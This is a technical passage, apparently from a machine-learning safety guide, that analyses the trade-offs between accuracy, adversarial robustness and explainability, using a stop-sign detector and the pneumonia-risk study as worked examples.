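With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

The result holds only if the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If p were 1, a classifier could use that feature alone and always be right. The attacker must also be able to shift all the weak features by at least twice their mean. If the limit were 0.015 instead of 0.06, the average of 40,000 weak features would again be three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, even under attack. The two classes must also overlap, so that the shifted features of one look like the natural features of the other.

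The weak features predict the label correctly in every natural environment and cause errors only when somebody manipulates them. More data would therefore not remove this conflict, and neither would the causal approach of Binkyte and colleagues, who recommend dropping correlations that fail when the environment changes.

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they effectively assumed no classifier for this task could be both very accurate and robust. Yet people seem to classify everyday images both very accurately and robustly. They respond that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

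### Well-separated classes and finite data

If images of different classes are far enough apart, the overlap in the theorem cannot occur. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such classes there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. A real stop-sign image is at least 2r from every other class, so after a change smaller than r it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, and the classifier still labels it correctly.

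Yang and colleagues then measured these distances in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while experiments typically use a limit of 0.031. The distance was smallest relative to the limit in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the distance was 0.094 and the limit 0.031. The SVHN distance excludes three faulty examples out of 73,257. By contrast, the limit in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is at least as large as the distance between the class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

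The measurements support this less strongly than the proof suggests. In a space of thousands of pixel values, almost any two photographs are far apart, even two of the same class, so the gaps between sampled images are weak evidence about images that nobody has taken. The proof also requires the complete set of possible images in each class, which no developer has. It shows that a good classifier exists for separated classes but not how to train one.

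The networks that Yang and colleagues trained in 2020 did lose accuracy when trained for robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its unaltered training images correctly, so its main weakness was in generalising to new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, sometimes helped. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a model's outputs for original and altered images, raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Adding it to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

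Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of accuracy to limited data. They show that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse. In one example, a linear model has three inputs whose true weights are (1, 0, 1), and training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data.

- From the single example (0, 0, 1) with output 1, training gives the weights (0, 0, 1). Only the first weight is wrong, by 1.
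- Adding the correct example (1, 1, 0) with output 1 changes the weights to (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now wrong by only ½, but the second, which was right, is also wrong by ½.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0, the average squared error in the first case is the variance of the first input. In the second case, it is a quarter of the sum of the first two inputs' variances. The extra example therefore increases the error if the second input's variance is more than three times the first's. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples in particular directions, so it can have the same effect. If this explanation is right, enough data should remove the loss of accuracy.

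On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues reported almost the opposite: adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on small training sets and reduced it on large ones, although the improvement was clear mainly for digits. A team working on road signs cannot assume either trend, and should compare ordinary and adversarial training on a quarter, half and all of its images to see how the difference in accuracy changes.

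Robust self-training needs no additional human labels. An ordinary model labels a large number of unlabelled images, and developers then train a robust model on these and the original labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both compared with plain adversarial training, at every size of labelled set they tried. Unlabelled driving video is cheap, so the method suits a stop-sign detector. But the robust model may learn the first model's systematic errors, such as missing half-hidden signs.

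### The gap in recent models

In practice, current models still lose accuracy on ordinary inputs when they are trained to resist adversarial ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, its robust models had 82–94% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 27–64% on adversarial inputs. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the ranges were 50–84% and 26–64%. These figures cover a selection of models and are not the best results achieved. The robust models were still substantially less accurate on ordinary inputs than ordinary models of the same architecture.

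A better architecture can improve both ordinary and robust accuracy. *EasyRobust* (2025) tested networks on ImageNet, also with a limit of 4/255. VGG13, an older network, had 49.1% ordinary and 23.1% robust accuracy. ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 1.3 points on ordinary accuracy and 4.3 points on robust accuracy. The team should therefore compare architectures before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

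For a given architecture, developers can adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness through the loss function. *FrameShield* (2025), which detects unusual events in video, also lost performance on ordinary inputs under adversarial training. Switching to the TRADES loss recovered a little of that performance but noticeably reduced robustness on every data set.

In object detection too, all the adversarial training schemes reviewed in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduced accuracy. RobustDet, whose architecture processes ordinary and adversarial images with different weights, had a higher mean average precision than two of those schemes on both kinds of image, but still lost some accuracy. According to *LipSSD* (2026), adversarial training for detectors usually depends on the attacker's assumed aim, the disturbance limit and the detection loss,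 so the protection may not carry over to other attacks. For example, a detector trained against attacks that make a sign disappear can remain vulnerable to attacks that change the sign's class or move its bounding box. *LipSSD* also says that defences with a mathematical guarantee are at an early stage for object detection.

A different approach is to leave the classifier alone and add a second component that flags manipulated inputs. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested one with classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training. The most robust of these classified 55.9% of attacked images correctly. With the added component, which flagged 73.0% of attacks, the combined system reached 83.1%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the expected figure would be

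1 − (1 − 0.559) × (1 − 0.730) = 88.1%

The measured result is five points lower because the misclassified images also tended to escape detection. The combined score also counts a flagged image as a success, even though the system may not have identified what the image shows. A flag helps a car only if the car can then do something safe, such as slow down or consult a map of stop signs. False alarms count against SR2 if the car brakes for them.

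### Two reinforcements

Accurate labels can make a model harder to attack. When a network fits a wrongly labelled image exactly, it learns a small region of wrong answers around that image, and an attacker can alter nearby images that the network classifies correctly so that they fall inside the region. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove that if images form tight groups, each from one class, and every group contains at least one wrong label, any model that fits all the labels is vulnerable throughout those groups. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a group of 200 images has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing at least one wrong label. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem, because few natural images fall inside the small regions. In one of their experiments with noisy copies of two handwritten digits, test error stayed near zero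 over a range of label error rates while error under attack rose sharply.

Networks fit fewer wrong labels when they are trained adversarially. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training digits, then trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network fitted every label, while the adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. It still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 random labels.

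The same tendency affects correct but unusual examples, which look much like mistakes to a model. In CIFAR-10, the training images that adversarial training failed to fit had higher memorisation scores than average, and the trained models also misclassified similar test images. A detector trained this way might fail to recognise the few stop signs that are oddly painted or badly damaged, while its average score falls only slightly.

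More detailed labels also improved robustness. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100 and added up its outputs within each broad class. It was more robust than a network trained directly on the broad classes at every limit they tried. This is a reason to reconsider merging the wildlife warnings into one class before training. If the team has enough images of each warning, it could keep the classes separate and merge the outputs afterwards.

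Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extend the proof to almost any distribution of images, but it requires too many examples to explain what happens in practice. For MNIST with a limit of 0.2, they estimate more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, although the effect already appears with 50,000. They suspect that the way networks generalise makes the effect worse.

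Their experiments also show that random label errors harm adversarial robustness more than human ones do. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong, and on labels with the same share of uniformly random errors. The network trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels, while the network trained on random errors was less robust. People tend to mislabel unusual images that have few neighbours, so the regions the network learns wrongly affect fewer other images. Systematic errors do more damage to ordinary performance, however, so an audit should record which kind of error it finds.

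The second reinforcement is between robustness and explainability. A developer can calculate how much a small change to each pixel would alter the loss, and display the results as a picture called an input gradient. Tsipras and colleagues found that these pictures look like noise for ordinary networks, but follow edges and other recognisable features for adversarially trained ones. They suggest that training a network against changes people ignore leads it to use features that people also use. This is encouraging but preliminary, because they judged the pictures by eye and call the experiments exploratory. A picture that looks sensible also does not prove that a tester could use it to find out why the detector missed a sign.

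### Does adversarial training help in fog?

A detector can be perfectly robust to adversarial changes within the usual limits and still fail in light fog, because fog changes pixels much more than those limits allow. For example, if fog replaces 30% of a dark pixel's value of 0.2 with light grey at 0.8, the pixel becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. This change of 0.18 is nearly six times the usual limit of 8/255.

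If fog hides faint textures before it hides the outline of a sign, a detector that relies less on faint textures should do better. But fog also reduces the contrast of the outline, so a detector trained to ignore small differences in brightness might miss the whole sign. A detector can also be trained directly on images altered to simulate bad weather, but *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites studies in which such data augmentation also reduced ordinary accuracy. Specialised training methods recovered part of the loss.

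The team can settle the question for its own detector by training three versions with the same architecture: one on ordinary images, one with adversarial training and one with added fog images. It then tests all three on the same real signs in each weather condition. Comparing two detectors on the same signs is more precise than comparing two separate recall figures, because the signs that both find or both miss do not affect the difference between them.

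Suppose that out of 400 signs in heavy fog, the adversarially trained detector finds 30 that the ordinary one misses, and misses 12 that the ordinary one finds. The net gain is 18 signs, or 4.5 percentage points. If the two detectors were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be about √(30 + 12), or 6.5 signs. The gain is 2.8 times that, so chance variation among the signs is unlikely to explain it. The team should still repeat the training several times, since the gain might come from one lucky training run. Until then, its matrix should list adversarial training and performance in fog as an untested pair.

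### The AMLAS fog check

Paterson and colleagues describe a direct check of the detector's performance in fog, meant to show that it is no worse than a highly competent human driver's. They use DeepCert, a tool for testing and formally verifying how a network responds to realistic disturbances. Developers write a mathematical model of fog with an adjustable level ε and combine it with the network. They then raise ε and record where performance becomes unacceptable. For each image in the verification set, formal verification can also prove that no fog level below some value changes the network's output.

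In an illustrative plot, mean average precision falls as fog thickens and drops below the 0.90 required by MLR1 when the fog level ε exceeds 0.5. If fog in normal operation never exceeds that level, the developers can argue that the model meets the robustness requirement for fog.

The argument depends on what a level of 0.5 means on the road. Suppose ε is the share of a pixel's value that fog replaces with grey. In uniform fog, this share grows with distance d according to

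ε = 1 − exp(−3.9 × d/V)

where V is the visibility, the distance at which a dark object's contrast with the sky falls to 2%. The table applies this formula to the 80 metres in SR1.

| Visibility | Fog level for a sign at 80 m | Distance at which the level reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.27 | 177 m |
| 450 m | 0.50 | 80 m |
| 200 m | 0.79 | 35 m |
| 100 m | 0.96 | 18 m |

A detector that works up to 0.5 on this scale covers the full 80 metres only if visibility is at least 450 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, it meets its precision requirement only within 18 metres of the sign. The team would have to improve the detector, make the car slow down in fog, or exclude dense fog from the conditions of use.

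The fog model has to resemble real fog, which is often patchy and scatters light from headlamps. The formal proof covers only the images in the verification set and the modelled disturbance. Paterson and colleagues warn that such proofs require too much computation for many industrial-sized networks, and that proofs about small pixel changes can become irrelevant to safety. They propose a separate method for the bounding boxes.

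### Choosing a limit and deciding what accuracy to give up

Benchmarks use limits such as 8/255 so that researchers can compare methods. A safety requirement should start from a hazard instead.

1. State the hazard and its possible causes. For a missed stop sign, these include fog, a dirty lens, a person who tampers with the sign and one who gains access to the camera's signal.
2. Estimate how much each cause can change the image. Someone with access to the signal can alter every pixel a little. Someone who can reach only the sign can alter a small area a lot, so a limit on the change per pixel does not describe that threat. The team needs a separate limit for each cause.
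3. Show the disturbed images to people. If they can no longer recognise the sign, the label is no longer justified and the hazard needs a remedy outside the model. The team should also check the distance between stop signs and other image patches. If two patches from different classes are less than twice the limit apart, an attacker can change both into the same image, and no model can classify both correctly under every allowed change.
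4. Set the limit above the largest credible disturbance, with a margin for measurement error, and state the recall and precision the detector must keep at that level.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images more than it needs to when the limit on the total change to each image is set unnecessarily high. When Sanyal and colleagues raised this limit fourfold on CIFAR-10, ordinary test accuracy fell from 92.8% to 81.6%. It was 95.3% without adversarial training.

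Before accepting such a loss, the team should estimate its effect on missed signs. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 2% of unaltered signs and 90% of attacked ones, while a robust version misses 5% and 40%. If a share s of all signs is under attack, the two miss equally many when

0.02(1 − s) + 0.90s = 0.05(1 − s) + 0.40s

which gives s = 5.7%. The robust detector therefore misses fewer signs overall only if more than about one sign in 18 is under attack. Yang and colleagues make a similar point when they note that a self-driving car will mostly meet regular street signs and only rarely adversarial ones.

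This average can understate the danger, because attackers choose their targets. They could pick the junction where a missed sign does the most harm, and one altered sign could cause every car with the same detector to miss it. If the team considers a missed sign under attack ten times as harmful as an ordinary miss, the robust detector becomes the better choice once about 0.6% of signs are under attack. It isn't easy to justify a specific value for either the relative harm or the share of signs under attack, so the team should calculate the result for a range of values.

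The team also needs to know which ordinary signs the robust detector no longer detects. It should compare recall, false detections and position error for each condition in MLR2, with separate results for damaged, distant and unusual signs. Tests under attack should include attack methods the developers did not use in training, and attacks on any component added to flag manipulated inputs. If the robust detector falls below the 95% required by SR1, its advantage under attack does not make up for the failure. The team should then try more unlabelled data, another architecture or a map of known signs before it considers relaxing the requirement.

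## Accuracy and explainability

When the stop-sign detector misses a sign, a developer wants to know what to change in the data or training. If the car then crashes, an investigator wants to know whether the miss caused the crash. One explanation rarely serves both, so the team should write down who will use an explanation and for what before asking how much accuracy they would give up for explainability.

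| Person | Task | Sign that the explanation is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find the cause of a group of errors and remove it | The correction reduces those errors on new data |
| Operator, such as a doctor | Decide whether to act on one output | The operator rejects more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones |
| Assessor | Judge whether the model relies on acceptable information in all the stated conditions | The assessor finds faults that someone planted in a trial model |
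| Investigator | Reconstruct one output after an accident | A second investigator reaches the same conclusion from the same records |

*What Clinicians Want* (2019), a pilot study with ten clinical stakeholders, defines explainability in healthcare by whether it helps clinicians calibrate their trust, which means relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Nobody can judge when to rely on the stop-sign detector while driving, because the car reaches each sign within seconds. The detector's explanations are for developers, assessors and investigators. The team has a reason to keep them private, because they can help an outsider copy the model.

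### Readable models and computed explanations

Some models are readable by construction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes them as models whose form the developer restricts, so that they are useful to someone or obey what experts know about the subject. A person can work through a short decision tree by hand. A generalised additive model is usually too long for that, but a reader can inspect each part of it separately:

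log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns flexible curves and adds terms for a few pairs of features. Developers can draw these pair terms as coloured maps.

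Even these models become unreadable if they grow too large. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limited decision trees to six levels because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. It used the number of nodes or non-zero weights as a proxy for readability, since measuring real understanding requires testing people.

An opaque model, such as a deep network or a sum of hundreds of decision trees, needs an explanation computed afterwards. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced an output. A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate the opaque one, either everywhere or, as in the widely used method LIME, only near one input. Fidelity measures how well it does so:

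fidelity = inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree / all inputs tested

For numerical outputs, developers often use R² instead. It is 1 if the surrogate matches the model perfectly, 0 if it does no better than always giving the model's average output, and negative if it does worse. Either way, fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, not how accurate they are.

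### Why readability might cost accuracy

Restricting a model's form cannot improve its best possible fit to the training data, because an unrestricted model could always take the restricted form, and it can make that fit much worse. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open. An additive model, which adds a separate contribution to the risk for each valve, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Adding a term for the pair of valves allows the model to classify all four correctly. Binkyte and colleagues expect such losses to be common, because highly expressive models often perform well by using complex correlations across many inputs, which people find hard to interpret.

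However, a restricted model may do better on new data because it overfits less, so this argument alone does not establish a conflict. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and past convictions. She argues that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on such data after ordinary preparation. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 factors contain an error, compared with 2% of forms with two.

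Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed data set. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. Rudin gives no figure for this improvement, and her examples come largely from her own projects, so independent comparisons matter.

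### Comparisons on tabular data

Most comparisons use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 data sets. The EBM had the highest mean AUC, 0.9188, ahead of the boosted-tree methods LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). Its lead came from the 16 synthetic data sets. Removing those from the averages leaves all three methods at about 0.908 or 0.909 on the 24 real ones. Readable models more compact than the EBM scored between 0.905 and 0.912 overall, so the accuracy lost for readability depended on how short the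 model had to be.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) provides the most careful test of equal accuracy. It attributes differences in reported accuracy to predictors that already contain the answer. The study defined a loss of up to 0.005 as negligible before the comparison. With one set of predictors, the EBM scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8430 for XGBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large network trained beforehand on many tables. The EBM did not trail any competitor by more than the margin. It also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor, so here readability also supported a fast response. Yet the EBM's individual predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of such pre-trained networks, because two models can have the same average score and still disagree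 about many people.

Readable models do not always perform as well as opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model had an AUC of 0.900 and an opaque model 0.917. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the additive model ranked about 100 in the wrong order and the opaque model about 83. Some of this gap may be due to the additive model's splines, smooth curves that can miss detail an EBM would learn.

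Matching XGBoost is also a weaker result than it used to be. Leaderboards for tabular methods use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). When *TabArena* (2025) introduced one such leaderboard, the best method's lead over a tuned ensemble of XGBoost models implied wins on about two-thirds of data sets. On the later version in *TabAbax* (2026), the leader's advantage implies wins on about 97%. The leaders are now mostly pre-trained networks similar to TabICL.

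*TabAbax* also reports results for 98 other classification data sets. The error of the best method on each was, on average, 31% lower than that of tuned linear ensembles, 23% lower than that of XGBoost ensembles and 10% lower than that of the leading network, Kumo-Tabular. An EBM that matches XGBoost may therefore be much less accurate than the best opaque model on some data, although the heart study found no such gap with older pre-trained networks.

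The choice of readable model also affects accuracy. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers, while linear models were near the bottom. For classification, the EBM had only a slight advantage, and no measured property of the data reliably predicted which method would do best. A team that tries only logistic regression may therefore blame readability for a gap in accuracy that another readable model would close. One candidate is the readable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025), which matched XGBoost on two data sets and did slightly worse on three in its developers' tests.

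### Images

A single pixel means little by itself because it may show part of a stop sign in one frame and part of a hedge in the next. A curve for each of six million pixel values would therefore be both unreadable and useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that developers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy.

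She and her colleagues tested this in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). Their network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the image with stored parts of training images, such as a typical head or wing. On 200 species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network built on the same base, and with some bases it was more accurate. It is much more accurate than an additive model of pixels could be, but less readable. The user can see which two parts the network matched, but the calculation of their similarity is still opaque. The network was tested only on classification, so the result doesn't cover the position error or the false detections of a stop-sign detector.

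The car can still use readable models after the detector. The detector turns each frame into boxes, classes and confidence scores, which are structured data, so Rudin's argument applies again. A rule such as "slow down if at least three of the last five frames contain a stop sign at the same place" is easy to inspect and test. Such rules do not explain why the detector missed a sign, but they confine the opaque part of the system to perception.

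### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that learned if-then rules produced the disturbing rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

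The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records were accurate, but they showed how patients fared after the care they received, while the hospital needed to know how dangerous it would be to send a patient home.

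Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with asthma, of whom 5% die with intensive care but 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for them is perfectly calibrated on the test data. If the hospital sends all 500 home because of this prediction, 100 die instead of 25.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature. But they worried that they could not tell which other harmful patterns the networks contained. For instance, pregnant women might also receive intensive treatment, and a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that they could see and change.

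Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model with pair terms, the type that EBMs implement, and also tested it on a much larger set of hospital records to predict 30-day readmission.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
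| Additive model with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable model was about as accurate as the opaque ones. Its small lead on pneumonia is uncertain, because the test set contained only about 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01. (Testing all the models on the same patients makes the comparison somewhat more precise.)

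Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, as well as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had suspected it because the rule-learning method had found no such rules. Examining one readable model can therefore reveal some, but not necessarily all, of the faults in an opaque model trained on the same data.

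An expert can repair the readable model by changing one term. If a patient's predicted risk would otherwise be 10% and the asthma term subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds, the prediction falls to 6.3%. Setting the term to zero restores 10%, and changing it to +0.5 gives 15.5%. Deleting the feature and retraining is riskier, because the other curves can change and the model may learn part of the same pattern from correlated features, such as wheezing.

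The curves also exposed a problem with the data. The heart-rate curve looked strange, and inspection showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. Staff had apparently entered zero for every rate they considered normal, so the data contained no values between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered an actual rate of 80 would have given the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Explainability can therefore improve data accuracy, which supports performance.

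The test AUC does not measure the benefit of these repairs. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower it slightly, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under ordinary care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Caruana and colleagues report neither the AUC after a repair nor any results for patients, so the conclusion that the repaired model would be safer is an inference, though a strong one, from how hospitals treated asthma.

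The method depends on someone recognising that a curve is wrong. Doctors know that asthma is dangerous, but Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 reflected retirement, different treatment of older people or chance. Reviewers could also miss a harmful pattern that looks medically plausible.

### Fidelity and missed errors

Rudin argues that an explanation computed after a model is trained must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, the developer could use the explanation instead of the model. It may be wrong in the very cases that matter for safety.

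Suppose an opaque two-class model is wrong on 300 of 10,000 test inputs, or 3%, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95%. The surrogate disagrees on 500 inputs, and those can include all 300 errors. An assessor who studies the surrogate then sees a model that makes none of the real model's mistakes. The surrogate is even more accurate than the model, since it is wrong on only the other 200 inputs. In general, if the model's error rate is e and the fidelity is F,

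share of the model's errors that the surrogate must reproduce ≥ 1 − (1 − F)/e

If the error rate e is 3%, a surrogate with a fidelity of 97% or less may reproduce none of the model's errors. To guarantee that it reproduces 90% of them, fidelity would have to be at least 99.7%. These are worst-case figures, so the team should measure fidelity separately on the errors it knows about, although this measurement can't cover errors that no test has found.

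A surrogate model can match the original model's outputs for different reasons. In Rudin's example, the original model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the model well with a rule based on race, even though the original model never uses race. An assessor relying on the surrogate would then look for the wrong fault.

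Saliency maps often leave out even more. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, computed for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. A tester can check for this by computing maps of one image for several classes. If the maps for "stop sign" and "speed limit" are alike, they show which parts of the image the detector used but not why it output one class rather than the other. Maps from adversarially trained networks tend to follow recognisable shapes more closely, but they need the same check.

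Explanation software can also contain ordinary bugs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes one found during development, when the code read the wrong entry in LIME's output and reversed every local explanation, so features that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The bug was noticed because fidelity became negative, and it led to a new test that explains a model whose output is known to rise with one feature and checks that the explanation has the right sign. The paper also gives some support to computed explanations. On its data, predictions reconstructed from the explanations were almost as accurate as the opaque model, and it concludes that an accurate opaque model with good explanations loses little. However, this result is an average and has the same weakness as overall fidelity.

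### Experiments with people

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people can act on it. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training images stood in snow, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning looked at ten of its predictions. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the images it had used. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25.

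In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on known artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tried were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to an artefact that the model did not use. A developer who suspects that a stop-sign detector relies on white road lines may be able to confirm it with a saliency map, but cannot rely on the map to reveal an artefact they do not suspect, such as a trace the simulator left in synthetic rain.

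Readable models can mislead people too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Those who could see the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An assessor needs to be able to catch a model's errors, which is a different skill from predicting its output.

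An explanation can make any output more convincing to operators, which is dangerous when the output is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The model's recommendations improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations instead made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

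None of these experiments involved trained safety assessors, so they do not show how well a team's own reviewers will do. The team can test this by planting faults in trial models and counting how many reviewers find them with and without explanations. The test needs about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share of reviewers who find the faults. A small team can instead have each reviewer examine many models.

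### Explanations in a safety case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) examines where explanations can contribute to a safety case, using a system that advises doctors when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. It concludes that explanations are valuable evidence but not sufficient to assure safety, which is consistent with the experiments with people.

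In the safety case for the stop-sign detector, explanations are most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose saliency maps highlight the white line beside the sign in 40 of 200 frames. The team can erase the line from 500 test images and run the detector again, since the maps alone do not prove that the detector needs the line. If recall falls from 97% to 81%, the detector relies on the line, and the team has to change the training data. If recall stays the same, the team can cite the result in the safety case as evidence that the detector does not depend on the line. In both cases the evidence comes from the changed images, so it remains valid even if the saliency maps were unfaithful.

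Explanations can also support other parts of the argument. During data management, they help developers find artefacts like the zero heart rates, and a log of the faults found and corrected is evidence that the team looked for them. When arguing for its choice of model, the team has to justify using an opaque model when a readable one was available. After deployment, an investigator needs the exact frame, the model version and the settings of the explanation method, because an explanation computed later from a retrained model describes a different component.

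An assessor should object if a safety case cites an explanation as direct proof that the model is correct. Clear saliency maps for a hundred detected signs give no information about the signs the detector missed.

### Deciding whether to accept an opaque model

The team can settle the choice for its own task by measuring what readability costs.

1. Train several readable models, including an EBM if the data are tabular. Give them the same data and as much tuning as the opaque candidates. Comparing a carefully tuned network with an untuned decision tree exaggerates the cost.

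2. Before looking at the results, set the largest loss that would be acceptable, as the heart study did. State it in terms of the hazard, such as missed high-risk patients, because an AUC averages over alarm thresholds that the hospital will never use.

3. Compare the models on the same cases. Suppose 1,000 patients in the pneumonia test data died, and each model may recommend the same number of patients for admission. The opaque model identifies 60 of the deaths that the readable one misses, and the readable one identifies 40 that the opaque one misses. The net loss is 20 patients, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(60 + 40) = 10 patients, or 1 point. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 4 points. If the limit is 3 points, the team has not shown that the loss is acceptable, and it would be wrong to report that the models are equally good because the difference is not significant.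 With four times as many deaths and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 1.0 and 3.0 points. The loss would then be real but just within the limit.

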